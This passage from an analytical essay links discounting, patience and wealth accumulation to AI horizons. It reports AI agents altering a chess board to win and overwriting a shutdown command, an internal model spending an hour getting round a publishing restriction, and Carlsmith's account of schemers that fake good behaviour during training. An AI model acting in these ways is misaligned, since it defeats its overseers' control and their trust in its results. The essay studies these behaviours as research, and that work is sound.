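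This can lead an agent to keep planning to save without ever doing it. Suppose an agent has k = 0.5 per year and receives one unit of income every year, which it can spend or put into a one-year deposit that pays 30%. If it deposits this year's unit, it gets 1.3 next year, which is worth 1.3/1.5, or about 0.87, today. That is less than the 1 it gets from spending now, so it spends the unit. For the unit it will receive in two years, spending is worth 0.5 today and depositing is worth 1.3/2.5, or 0.52, so it plans to start saving then. Two years later it makes the same calculation and postpones saving again.

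The agent refuses a one-year deposit but accepts a five-year one at the same interest rate, because over five years a unit grows to about 3.71, which is worth 1.06 units to the agent today. It would also sign a contract today that forced it to save from the third year on.

Sozou offers an explanation that makes hyperbolic discounting look more reasonable. An agent that doesn't know the hazard rate should average its chance of survival over the possible rates, and it is likely to survive into the distant future only if the rate is low. If its beliefs about the rate follow an exponential distribution with mean k, its average chance of surviving t years is exactly 1/(1 + kt).

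But an agent that discounts for this reason would keep to its plan. Each year it survives is evidence that the hazard is low, and after t years its estimate falls from k to k/(1 + kt). In the deposit example, the estimate starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.33 after one year and 0.25 after two. A one-year deposit is then worth 1.3/1.25, or 1.04, so the agent starts saving in the third year as it intended. Uncertainty about danger can explain why an agent wants to save later, but not why it then fails to. It might fail if, for example, it kept discounting just as steeply however long it survived.

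It isn't clear whether language models discount in this way. *Utility Engineering (2025)* finds that a hyperbolic curve closely fits the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that the fit improves as models get larger. It infers that larger models place considerable weight on future value. That follows only if k is small enough, since at k = 10 per year a reward ten years away keeps only about 1% of its weight. The analysis also leaves out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. In *Sparks of Rationality (2026)*, most of the models tested did not show the expected pattern, in which a larger premium or a shorter delay makes waiting more likely. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model (2026)* recommends checking whether a fitted curve stays stable across contexts. Even a stable curve would come from hypothetical choices made at one moment, and wouldn't show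 whether the model keeps to a savings plan later.

### When two agents have no order of patience

*Comparative Patience* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that it is harder than it seems to rank agents by patience and find the point at which they begin to accumulate. Whitmeyer defines Alice as more patient than Bob if moving rewards later, while keeping their total the same, never reduces the value of any stream of rewards by a larger proportion for her than for him.

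Suppose Alice has a discount factor of 0.9 and Bob 0.5, and both expect one unit now and another in five years. If the later unit comes a year late, Alice loses about 3.7% of the stream's value and Bob loses about 1.5%. Bob loses less because he placed little value on that unit to begin with. But if the first unit comes a year late, Bob loses more. Whitmeyer proves that when the future has no end date, his definition of patience ranks two agents with constant discount factors only if their factors are equal.

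This doesn't undermine the thresholds for saving, which need only a weaker ranking of patience that Whitmeyer attributes to John Quah and Bruno Strulovici. On their definition, Alice is more patient than Bob if she prefers the later of two prizes whenever he does. Anyone with a discount factor of 0.9 is then more patient than anyone with 0.5, and will make every simple investment the other would.

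Even this ranking fails once one of the agents discounts hyperbolically. An agent with a constant factor of 0.8 accepts the one-year deposit at 30%, which the earlier agent with k = 0.5 refuses. But if both must make a binding choice between one unit today and ten units in 15 years, only the hyperbolic agent waits, because the ten units are worth about 1.18 to it and about 0.35 to the other. The agent with the constant factor would build up a trading business with a quick turnover, while the hyperbolic agent would plant a forest, provided it could not sell the saplings early.

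Even with a constant discount factor, more patience can change a choice and then change it back, as at the fork where a gain of 50 comes just before a loss of 50. *Comparing experiments in discounted problems (2024)* gives a similar example with two sources of information. An agent that makes the same choice at a low and a high discount factor may therefore choose differently at one in between.

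## Whether training on short horizons produces short-sighted AI

Designs such as MONA and the boxed agent rely on myopic training to remove the incentive to prepare for later. But the trained system could still act for the sake of outcomes beyond the intended horizon. Training may have given credit over a longer period than the designers intended, which has happened in experiments with small learners. Or the system may have learned a goal that extends further than any credit it received, though the support for this possibility is mostly theoretical.

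### Goals that reach beyond the episode

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "episode" for the stretch of time over which training directly pressures a model to do well. Wanting a high reward on the current episode is different from wanting as much reward as possible over all time, and he thinks people sometimes move too quickly from one to the other. Reinforcement learning makes actions that led to more reward more likely, but this leaves open what objective, if any, the model acquires.

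Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, and coins are the only gold things in its environment. The model may learn to want coins or to want gold of any kind, and nobody could tell which until it came across a gold cupcake that was easier to reach than a coin. The same ambiguity can arise about time. If nothing the model does in one episode affects the next, a model that wants coins today and a model that wants coins forever will both collect as many as they can today. Both get the same reward in training, so the reward doesn't favour the short-sighted one. If both then get a job in which each day's earnings carry over to the next, only the model that wants coins forever has a reason to save.

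A model with a long-range goal may also earn high reward on purpose. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it tries to score well on the episode in order to get power later, for itself or for other AIs. He compares it to a dissident who, to avoid being sent for re-education, makes widgets and shouts slogans as a loyalist would. A schemer has to understand that it is in training and what training rewards, care about what happens after the episode, and believe that scoring well now will help it reach its long-range goal.

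Such a model also needs patience, because it puts off pursuing its own goal. Suppose it could either misbehave now and achieve one unit of that goal before its developers correct it, or behave well for 100 episodes and then achieve ten units. It waits only if 10 × γ¹⁰⁰ is greater than 1, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.977 per episode. A model with a lower discount factor can still care about later episodes, but it is too impatient to scheme in this example.

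Carlsmith notes that a model that cares only about the episode may also fake good behaviour to gain power within it, especially if the episode is long.

### How training pressure could remove such goals

Preparing for later episodes usually takes effort that could have earned reward in this one. Suppose two kinds of model start out equally common, but one spends 1% of its effort on later episodes and so earns 1% less reward. If each round of training multiplied the number of each kind in proportion to its reward, the far-sighted kind would make up less than 1% of the total after 500 rounds. Real training adjusts a single network and doesn't work quite like this, but a small loss of reward can still matter if training selects against it for long enough.

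How much it matters depends on what Carlsmith calls slack, the room that training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum. A low-slack process is like a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind, while a high-slack one is like a firm where employees can relax and only need to make some profit sometimes. He guesses that reinforcement learning currently leaves more slack than the earlier stage, when a language model learns to predict text, and that developers could reduce it by training for longer and on more data. He is unsure how useful the concept will be.

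Low slack has no effect on a goal that doesn't reduce reward during training. To expose such a goal, developers have to put the model in situations where pursuing it would reduce reward, which Carlsmith calls "mundane adversarial training". For time horizons, they could offer the model a choice between one coin now and five coins in the next episode, and reward it only for the coins it collects now. A model that also wants coins in future episodes would tend to take the five and lose reward, so training would select against its long-range goal.

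This is a good reason to expect some short-sightedness from myopic training. Carlsmith himself thinks it natural to expect goals close to reward on the episode, because training can detect and penalise goals that differ from it. But a schemer that recognised the offer as part of training would take the single coin. Developers also can't stage every situation that matters, such as one in which the model really is out of their control or the date really is ten years later. So myopic training works best on models that don't understand their training, and it may work badly on the capable models people worry about most.

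### Learners that exploited a future they were meant to ignore

A training program can encourage foresight even when its discount factor is zero. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In their version, a single agent plays each round against its own previous move.

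| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, whatever it did last time. It should therefore cooperate if its discount factor is above 0.5. The researchers set the factor to 0, so an agent that behaved as intended would always defect.

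Agents that learned by simple reinforcement learning almost never cooperated. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each agent's learning rule still ignored the next reward. Cooperating agents tended to have higher rewards when the program compared them, so it copied those agents.

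Cooperation also appeared without any copying. Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with a discount factor of 0. A correlation distorted its estimates. While the agent favours cooperating, it has usually just cooperated, so its cooperative moves usually get the higher rewards that follow cooperation. If it spent half its time favouring each move and, as in the experiment, acted at random 10% of the time, its average reward would be about −0.1 for cooperating and −0.4 for defecting. Defecting would look worse, although it earns a reward 0.5 higher in every situation.

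Krueger and colleagues tried to fix the problem by rotating the agents through several copies of the environment, so that each agent's cooperation benefited the next agent to arrive. This reduced cooperation almost to its level without population-based training, but cooperation still reached 20% when ten agents were compared after every move.

The fix failed in a simulated news service, where a recommender had to predict which type of article each user would click on. Its choices changed users' interests and how often they came back, so it could become more accurate by making users more predictable. Over 20 runs, population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a test on weak systems could have missed it.

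These learners were tiny, and the agent in the game had only one adjustable number, so it makes little sense to ask what it wanted. The experiments therefore don't show that myopic training gives systems long-range goals, but they do show that selecting between systems can reward later effects, whatever the discount factor in the code. For example, a company might train a chatbot on single replies but keep whichever version has the most returning users after a month, which would select for effects that take a month to appear. If the company compared only three versions a year, this selection would probably be weak, because small populations cooperated less in the experiments.

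### Asking language models whether they would wait

Researchers can ask a language model whether it would rather have some money now or more later. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of tests of economic decision-making, got the most orderly answers. It asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum in a month, six months, a year or five years. It asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and looked for the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices.

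The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A reliability score, which is 1 if the choices fit a single rate perfectly, ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 and tended to be higher for newer models. In another test, on six models, the researchers gave the user one of 36 names. Differences between models explained 97.9% of the variation in the rates, and the names had no significant effect.

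The models' discount rates of 4–11% are about those of an ordinary investor, but they may not show how patient the models themselves are. The models were choosing for someone else, and a conventional financial adviser might use roughly the same rates. When the researchers specified the user's annual rate, anywhere from 1% to 20%, the models they tested chose in line with it at least 94% of the time. Their default rates may therefore only reflect what they expect users to want.

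Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, changed the instructions more drastically, telling models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. They gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a sum paid soon (19 cents, for example) and 20 cents in four weeks, and asked each for the number of the first question where it would choose to wait. The answers implied discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95, so the instructions could shift a model's factor by at most 0.33.

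Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that. Both also chose earlier payment when told to imagine a national disaster and later payment when told to act as a finance minister. When told to act as an AI, they leaned towards later payment. Some other models gave the same answer every time or answered inconsistently, and GPT-4o tended to become less patient when told to be future-oriented. The list also couldn't measure high levels of patience. If the factor of 0.95 applies to a wait of three or four weeks, it compounds to only 0.4 or 0.5 over a year, so a model with a horizon of two years would give the same answer as one with a horizon of two centuries.

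### How much the order of the options matters

The largest of these studies is *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, which put 960 questions to each of 30 models. Each question offered $20,000 in six months or a sum between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. The researchers varied the order of the options, their labels, the framing and the deadline by which the money mattered. The table shows how often some of the models chose the ten-year option when there was no deadline.

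| Model | Ten-year option listed second | Ten-year option listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |

Haiku and Sonnet mostly chose whichever option came second, so their apparent mild preference for waiting, averaged over both orders, is an artefact of the layout. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 leaned towards the long term. But going from $20,000 to $100,000 over nine and a half years is a return of about 18% a year, so anyone with a lower discount rate should wait. The two models' answers therefore rule out little more than extreme impatience. GPT-5.4 did respond to the size of the reward, choosing to wait 62.5% of the time for $100,000 and every time for $300,000.

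Haiku 4.5's choices also depended a lot on the question. In *EconEvals* its reliability score was 0.82, whereas a model that always took the second option would score about 0.5. It seems to have compared amounts and dates there, when choosing for a user between $100 and a slightly larger sum, but mostly ignored them in the other study.

The questions with deadlines tested something closer to ability. When the money had to arrive within one, two or five years, only the six-month option met the deadline. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 chose it every time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model that the researchers examined most closely, chose it about half the time, because it took whichever option was listed first. Yet the same model steadily preferred the long-term option when there was no deadline, so it could favour the future without being able to work out which option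 would arrive in time.

On a standard 27-question test, models from the Qwen3 family looked three to eight times more patient than people. Their hyperbolic discounting constant k was below 0.005 per day, against about 0.013 for human subjects, so a reward a year away kept at least 35% of its weight instead of 17%. The researchers then searched for the delayed sum at which each model would switch to waiting, up to 20 times the immediate one. A four-billion-parameter model, asked to reason before answering, chose $31 immediately over $620 in a week. When answering as a heroin user, it refused to wait for $924 but agreed to wait for $925, although in both cases it gave written reasons for taking the money now. With answers like these, a fitted discount rate depends on the questionnaire as much as on the model.

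*Sparks of Rationality* found inconsistent choices in most models, including several that reason before they answer. The newest large models choose more consistently, which is some evidence that they have stable defaults. But the choices were hypothetical, so they don't show whether a model would give up something in its current task for a benefit after the task ends.

### Power-seeking within a single task

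Experiments on power-seeking come closer to testing how models act, but *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes how they often measure substitutes such as escaping human control. In one experiment, researchers asked AI agents to play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. The agents occasionally altered the board in their favour, especially when told that they could not win by normal play. In another, researchers gave models maths problems and told them partway through to shut themselves down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command, sometimes even after being explicitly told not to.

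Neither result requires a goal beyond the episode. A model that cares only about winning this game has a reason to move the pieces, and one that wants to finish the maths problems has a reason to keep running until it does. BoMAI, the boxed agent, would want to keep its operator in the room for the same reason. The models in these experiments also could not gather anything and keep it for later use, so the results provide little evidence about accumulation.

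The maths experiment would be more informative if the researchers sent the shutdown command after the last problem. Resistance at that point would be harder to explain as an attempt to finish the task, although the model might still be imitating stories about machines that refuse to be shut down.

### Longer tasks and longer episodes

Developers have strong commercial reasons to build AI that can work for longer without help. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this by the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a figure of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and regarded measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its existing tasks.

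METR calls this task length a time horizon, but it measures ability, not how far ahead a system cares. It is measured in the hours a human would need, however long the AI takes. As task length grows, we learn that a system can carry longer plans through to the end, but not whether it would accept a worse result on one task to be better placed for the next.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) illustrates the difference with an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it had been told to share its results only inside the company, but it spent an hour getting past a restriction to publish them where a benchmark's instructions said to put them.

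OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, because each step could look acceptable when the sequence wasn't. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The model persisted in order to publish the result or solve the problem it was working on, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it was saving anything for a later job. Some of the trouble arose because the models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and training them to remember produced a model that stayed within bounds for longer. Forgetting instructions would be no less dangerous in a system that gave no weight to the future.

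Longer tasks affect a model's time horizon through training. If developers score a week-long project only when it ends, an action on Monday gets credit for what happens on Friday. The model may then learn to invest early in the week, and where resources grow quickly, a week is long enough for accumulating them to be worthwhile. It could give equal weight to outcomes on every day through Friday and no weight to anything later. Longer projects would therefore reduce the safety that short episodes provide, even if the model never came to care about what happens after a project ends.

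It might also learn a goal without a fixed end date. A model that trains on jobs lasting an hour, a day and a week can do well on all of them by aiming to finish whatever job it has. If someone then asks it to run a business indefinitely, resources never stop being useful to it. This could happen even if no developer rewarded it for anything beyond a week. Whether models generalise this way has to be tested, and the questionnaires about money don't settle it.

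### Measuring how far ahead a system cares

A better test would let an agent help a future run only by doing worse at its current task. Suppose researchers tell an agent running a small simulated shop to make as much profit as it can today. It can spend part of today's budget on shelves that will bring in money only in the next run. In a control condition, the researchers tell it that they will demolish the shelves overnight. An agent that cares only about today should never buy the shelves. If the agent buys them only when they will survive, it probably cares about the later run.

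Varying the return would measure how much the agent discounts future runs. If it gives up $1 today for $2 in the next run but not for $1.50, its discount factor is between 0.5 and 0.67 per run. If it gives up $1 for $1.50 ten runs later, its factor is above 0.96. This is the same trade as in Krueger and colleagues' game, where an agent with a factor above 0.5 should cooperate. Researchers could then change what the agent ultimately wants the money for and see whether it saves the same amount each time. That would test both how patient the agent is and whether it accumulates money whatever its goal.

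The agent might still buy shelves because it thinks the shopkeeper would want them, so the instructions have to make clear that only today's profit counts. A more serious problem is that a schemer would not buy shelves if it recognised the test. A positive result would therefore be more informative than a negative one, particularly for very capable models.

Looking inside the model might eventually help. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports that, in the small Qwen3 model, whether an answer favoured the short or the long term could be read from layer 26 of 36 with 99% accuracy. Adding a signal to the model's internal activity to change its preference worked best at layers 19 to 22, where it multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, and had much less effect at layer 26. So a preference may be easiest to read at one layer and easiest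 to change at another, and a monitor that reads it well may not be reading what drives the choice. The experiments used questions about short-term and long-term options in a single exchange, and the paper leaves longer tasks, in which an agent could save something, to future work.

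## Whether patience wins in real economies

In Becker's model, the most patient household ends up with all the capital. Patient owners in old countries have had a long time to gain on impatient ones, and wealth there is very unequal. Yet many people who aren't especially patient still own houses, pensions and shares. Economists have therefore looked for changes to the model's assumptions that would let impatient households keep some capital.

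### Models in which impatient households keep capital

Becker's economy has only one steady state, but an economy may never reach a steady state. In a discrete-time example by the economist Stern, less patient households repeatedly return to owning capital.

An impatient household may save when its wage is high so that it doesn't go short when its wage is low. Suppose its wage alternates between 3 and 1, its savings earn nothing and it can't borrow. With a discount factor of 0.8 and σ = 1, it saves about 0.78 in each high-wage period and spends it in the next, so it consumes about 2.22 and then about 1.78. It is too impatient to keep the savings any longer, so it never builds a fortune.

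Such examples drop the assumption that capital income always rises with the capital stock. Without it, the stock may keep fluctuating, and wages with it. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* reviews attempts to restore the original result. Becker, Dubey and Mitra showed in 2014 that a weaker condition is enough, namely that the largest income any household could have rises with the stock. Borissov restored the result by having employers pay wages before production instead of after. But the stock can still cycle even when households may borrow a limited amount.

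The exception disappears in Mitra and Sorger's version, where time runs continuously. Over a very short period nearly all the machines survive, so owners with more machines end the period with more, even if profits have fallen. The exception is also modest, because the household in the example spends its savings every second period and never builds up a lasting share.

In Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey's model, a household's discount rate is not constant but rises as it grows richer, so people become more impatient as they become better off. Suppose a household's discount rate is 2% plus one percentage point for every million it owns, and wealth earns 5%. If it starts with less than three million, it saves until it has three million, and if it starts with five million, it spends down to three. A more patient household, whose rate starts at 1%, stops at four million. The less patient household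 then keeps three sevenths of their combined wealth indefinitely.

Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, object that rich people don't seem to accumulate less as they grow richer. They keep each person's discount factor fixed and drop the assumption that the owner lives forever. Each person has a constant chance d of dying in any period, and the heir inherits the wealth but draws a new discount factor at random. A person accumulates if their discount factor is at least

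1/((1 + r)(1 − d))

where r is the return after wear on capital. With a return of 5% and a 2% yearly chance of death, the threshold is about 0.972, or a discount rate of about 2.9%. A patient person who lives long enough retires and lives off capital, while an impatient one who lives long enough runs out. If a quarter of people are above the threshold, the chance that four heirs in a row are accumulators is 1 in 256. Large fortunes therefore keep forming and dissolving.

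In this model, too, patience benefits others. In Andolfatto and Redekop's computed examples, a general increase in patience raises wages, income and wealth, though they didn't prove this result. They suggest that governments could create "artificial patience" through compulsory pension saving or lower taxes on investment income.

Bouché and Pakhnin drop the assumption of a fixed population. New households, which live forever, keep arriving with no wealth, and existing households don't take them into account when they save. Each arrival spreads the capital over more people, which can keep the return on capital above the discount rate of the most patient group. Suppose the most patient households have a discount rate of 2%, others have a rate of 3%, and the return settles at 3.5%. Both groups want to save, and both own capital. If the return settles at 2.5% instead, only the most patient group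 wants to save and owns capital.

Bouché and Pakhnin prove that their economy has exactly one stationary state, provided capital and labour are substitutes and σ is constant. Depending on the parameter values, either the most patient own all the capital in that state or others own some too. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move the economy from the first outcome to the second. Public debt does this partly because government bonds absorb savings that would otherwise push down the return.

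### When patience makes an owner easier to threaten

Patience is a disadvantage in some kinds of conflict. *Evolution of Impatience* describes a game between farmers, who grow wheat, and sheriffs, who demand part of it. The sheriff observes how patient a farmer is, invests in the means of punishment and demands an amount of wheat. A farmer who refuses to hand it over is punished one period after the harvest. An impatient farmer cares little about this later punishment and has little reason to comply, so the sheriff demands less from him.

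Impatient farmers also gain less from planting, because they plant less. Suppose planting k units of wheat yields √k, and a sheriff who invests k units can destroy about 1.4 times as much. A farmer with a discount factor of 1 gains 0.25 from planting but pays a patient sheriff 1. A farmer with a factor of 0.5 gains 0.19 but pays the sheriff only 0.25. The impatient farmer does better if sheriffs make up more than a twelfth of the population.

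Evolution in the model favours whoever collects the most wheat in total, without discounting. Sheriffs therefore become ever more patient, since patient sheriffs invest more in threats and collect more. Farmers settle at an intermediate level of patience. If each meeting with a sheriff also brings the farmer one extra unit of wheat, say because the sheriff offers protection, the population in this example settles at about 8% sheriffs, and the farmers' discount factor at about 0.76. The economy would produce the most if farmers were instead patient and planted enough, while sheriffs were impatient and didn't invest in threats.

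The result depends on sheriffs being able to observe patience or infer it, for example from how a farmer's parents behaved. If they can't, patient farmers win. Wheat also doesn't carry over from one round to the next, so a patient farmer can't build up a fortune and hire guards. The model gives a reason why patience might fail to spread, but it leaves out the accumulation of wealth, where patience helps most. Its logic does apply to some real bargaining. In research the paper cites on the oil cartel OPEC, less patient members need a larger share of the profits to keep to the agreement.

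### Patience and wealth in Denmark

Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020), in *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, compared people's choices in an experiment with Danish records of their wealth. They invited 27,613 people born between 1973 and 1983 who had lived in Copenhagen at the age of seven. About 13% took part, and the analysis covers 3,620 of them. Participants divided real money between a payment in eight weeks and one in 16 weeks. Money left for the later date earned interest, at five different rates. Those who left more for the later date counted as more patient.

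From 2001 to 2015, the most patient third ranked on average six to seven percentiles higher in wealth for their age than the least patient third. They owned 215,000 kroner (about $33,000) more on average, a gap of roughly half the median person's wealth. Patience predicted wealth rank about as well as education did, and half as well as parents' wealth did.

Patient people might be richer because they study longer, earn more or inherit more. After controlling for 70 such factors, Epper and colleagues still found about three quarters of the original association between patience and wealth, and they conclude that saving explains part of it. They can't be certain, since nobody can assign patience at random.

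Wealth might also make people patient instead of the other way round. Epper and colleagues found evidence against this in a survey that had asked 2,548 people born between 1952 and 1955 about their time preferences when they were 18 to 21. The answers predicted how rich these people were three decades later.

Patience made almost no difference to wealth near the bottom of the distribution, where people can't borrow more and so can't run their wealth down further. At the 95th percentile, its effect was about three times the average. This is roughly what the theory predicts.

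But the overall gap is small compared with what we would expect from a theory in which the most patient end up with everything. The gap also already existed in 2001, when the participants were in their late teens or twenties and had had little time to save. Epper and colleagues interpret its stability as a sign of deep and lasting causes. One of these could be help from patient parents, which the controls for parental wealth may only partly capture. The figures also don't show whether saving kept widening the gap in kroner, because that gap can grow while the difference in wealth ranks stays the same.

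The experiment ranks people by patience but doesn't measure the discount rates they use when they save. Epper and colleagues estimated an average rate between 39% and 51% a year. Under the saving rule with σ = 1 and a return of 5%, people with a rate of 45% would lose half their wealth in less than two years, but most of the participants had substantial savings or property.

Evidence for whole countries is similar. *Cross-country variation in patience, persistent current account imbalances and the external wealth* reports that countries with more patient people tend to run lasting current account surpluses, meaning they earn more abroad than they spend there and so build up foreign assets. This holds both worldwide and within the euro area. Countries last much longer than people, so the effects of patience have more time to accumulate. But countries also differ in their pension systems, exports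 and age structure, which could explain some of the surpluses.

### How much difference in patience the models need

Economists can also start from the observed distribution of wealth and work out how far discount rates would have to differ to produce it. Per Krusell and Anthony Smith did this for the United States in 1998. In their basic model, everyone has the same discount factor, and wealth differs only because some people have been luckier with employment. In a second version, a household has one of three discount factors, which correspond to rates of about 2.9%, 4.4% and 5.9% a year. At any time, 80% of households have the middle one. A household with the highest or lowest keeps it for about 50 years on average, roughly a generation.

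| | Same discount factor | Three discount factors | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth held by the richest 1% | 3% | 24% | 30% |
| Share held by the richest 5% | 11% | 55% | 51% |
| Share held by the richest 20% | 35% | 88% | 79% |
| Gini coefficient of wealth | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

In the model, a difference of three percentage points between the most and least patient households is enough to produce about as much wealth inequality as exists in real economies. If the differences lasted forever, the most patient tenth would eventually own nearly everything. Wealth stays more spread out in the model because patient families become less patient after a generation or two.

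Krusell and Smith chose the three rates to match the data, so the close fit doesn't show that patience is the cause. Differences in returns may produce the same inequality. *Sources of U.S. Wealth Inequality* points out that standard models produce little more inequality in wealth than in earnings, although the actual Gini coefficient is typically well below 0.5 for earnings and around 0.8 for wealth. Its own model lets households hold different portfolios. A family that owns a successful firm can grow rich at an ordinary saving rate, so the size of its fortune doesn't show how patient it is.

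### What happened to people who tried to save for centuries

A few people have tried to make money grow for generations after their death. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5% to young married craftsmen who had finished an apprenticeship. He calculated that after 100 years each fund would hold £131,000. Each city could then spend £100,000 on public works and leave the rest to grow to about £4 million over the next century.

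At the exchange rate of Franklin's time, about $4.44 to the pound, that is some $18 million. When the 200 years ended in 1990, Boston's fund held nearly $5 million and Philadelphia's a little over $2 million, and prices had risen more than tenfold. The growth was slower mainly because the funds had trouble earning 5%, not because a court stopped the plan or an heir spent the money. Some borrowers didn't repay, and there were fewer young craftsmen to lend to as factories replaced workshops. Boston did better partly because its managers moved money out of these loans and into other investments. Franklin planned for the long term and assumed a sensible rate of return, but he fixed the use of the money two centuries ahead.

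Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left his family a modest part of his fortune and ordered trustees to let the rest, about £600,000, accumulate until every descendant alive at his death had died. The money would then go to a few male heirs. The family challenged the will, but the courts upheld it. At 5% a year, £600,000 would have grown to about £10.7 million by 1856, when the last of those descendants died. By most accounts the fortune was by then hardly larger than at the start, because lawyers and managers had taken nearly all of the growth.

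Many people feared that Thellusson's trust would make a single family rich enough to rival the state. Before the outcome was known, Parliament passed the Accumulations Act 1800, which limited how long trustees could add income to the capital. The Act, which didn't apply to Thellusson's own will, let the person setting up a trust choose, for example, their own lifetime or the 21 years after their death. At 5%, money grows about 2.8-fold in 21 years, compared with 18-fold in the 59 years that Thellusson's trust lasted.

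The law has since loosened. In 2009, England and Wales repealed the limit on accumulating income for most new private trusts, which can now last 125 years, long enough for money at 5% to grow about 445-fold. Charities there can still generally accumulate income for only 21 years. Several American states let trusts last forever. American foundations can last forever too, subject to the 5% spending floor, which dates from a federal law of 1969. A foundation that falls short pays a tax of 30% of the missing amount, and of 100% if it still doesn't spend it. A foundation that earns 7% and spends 5% can still grow by about 2% a year before inflation.

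Some donors don't want their money to last. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, thought permanent endowments tie later generations to outdated purposes. He told the trustees of his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death, and they finished in 1948. A patient donor may reasonably spend early, because helping a child to read now can bring larger benefits in 50 years than investing the money would.

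Institutions that save for centuries also attract people who want what they own. English monasteries had accumulated land for hundreds of years when Henry VIII took nearly all of it between 1536 and 1541. Medieval kings had already restricted gifts of land to the Church for similar reasons. The monasteries were very patient, but they lost their land because their wealth made them worth robbing and they had few soldiers to defend it.

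A trust run by AI would avoid some of these obstacles, which explain much of what happened to Franklin's and Thellusson's money. It could have very low costs, no heirs with other tastes, and the judgement to change its investments when there are no more apprentices to lend to. But because it would be more likely to grow large, it would also be more likely to meet the obstacle that Thellusson's will met in Parliament.

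### Critics of Trammell and Patel

Trammell and Patel forecast that full automation would let the most patient and richest owners take an ever larger share. Their forecast has met three main criticisms. The economist Brian Albrecht questions its assumption about returns. The argument is strongest if the return on capital stays high no matter how much people accumulate, but in the past it usually hasn't.

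They reply that, under full automation, only natural resources would hold down the return on capital. Suppose these keep their present 5% share of income, and the return starts at 20% before wear and 15% after it. Each doubling of capital reduces the return before wear by only about 3.4% of its value. After capital has grown a thousandfold, the return after wear is still about 9%. It falls to 5%, where an owner with a 5% discount rate would stop saving, only after capital has grown about a millionfold.

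Even if Albrecht is right, falling returns don't protect the impatient owner's share of wealth, as Becker's economy shows. They help impatient people only through wages, so the dispute matters more for how well those people would live than for who would own the wealth.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, doubts that today's property rights would survive such a change. The fate of the monasteries supports him, and people living on almost no wages would have a strong motive to vote for redistribution or seize wealth by force. A defender of the forecast could answer that owners with armies of machines would be harder to dispossess than monks. Governments have also often limited fortunes without seizing them, as with the Accumulations Act and the foundation rules. Trammell and Patel propose a progressive tax on capital, so their forecast describes what happens if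 nobody intervenes. Both sides could agree that patient owners would win under current rules but disagree about how long those rules would last.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes widely read commentary on AI, objects that the forecast assumes people would stay in control. If machines could do everything better, including running companies, fighting and persuading, it isn't obvious why they would keep handing the income to human shareholders. It would then matter little which humans had saved most. Trammell and Patel can reply that they ask what follows if people do keep control, which matters because many plans for the future assume they will. This is a fair defence of their economics, but it doesn't make the outcome more likely.

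If AI systems owned property themselves, the argument about patience would apply to them. Among AIs that earned similar returns and respected one another's property, those that saved most would come to own a larger share of the wealth. AIs would also not have the short lives and heirs that have slowed human dynasties. But patience would help them only after they had secured their property, and the contest over who controls it might be quick and depend more on strength than on saving.

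*Should we expect the future to be good?* casts doubt on Christiano's more general prediction that far-sighted people will gain influence as well as wealth. Influence is harder to store than money. Political favours can't be called in once the people who owe them have died, and a movement that waits may find that a less patient one has already written the constitution. Where early, irreversible victories are common, an agent that cares about the distant future should spend heavily at the start, and to an observer it would look as impatient as its rivals.
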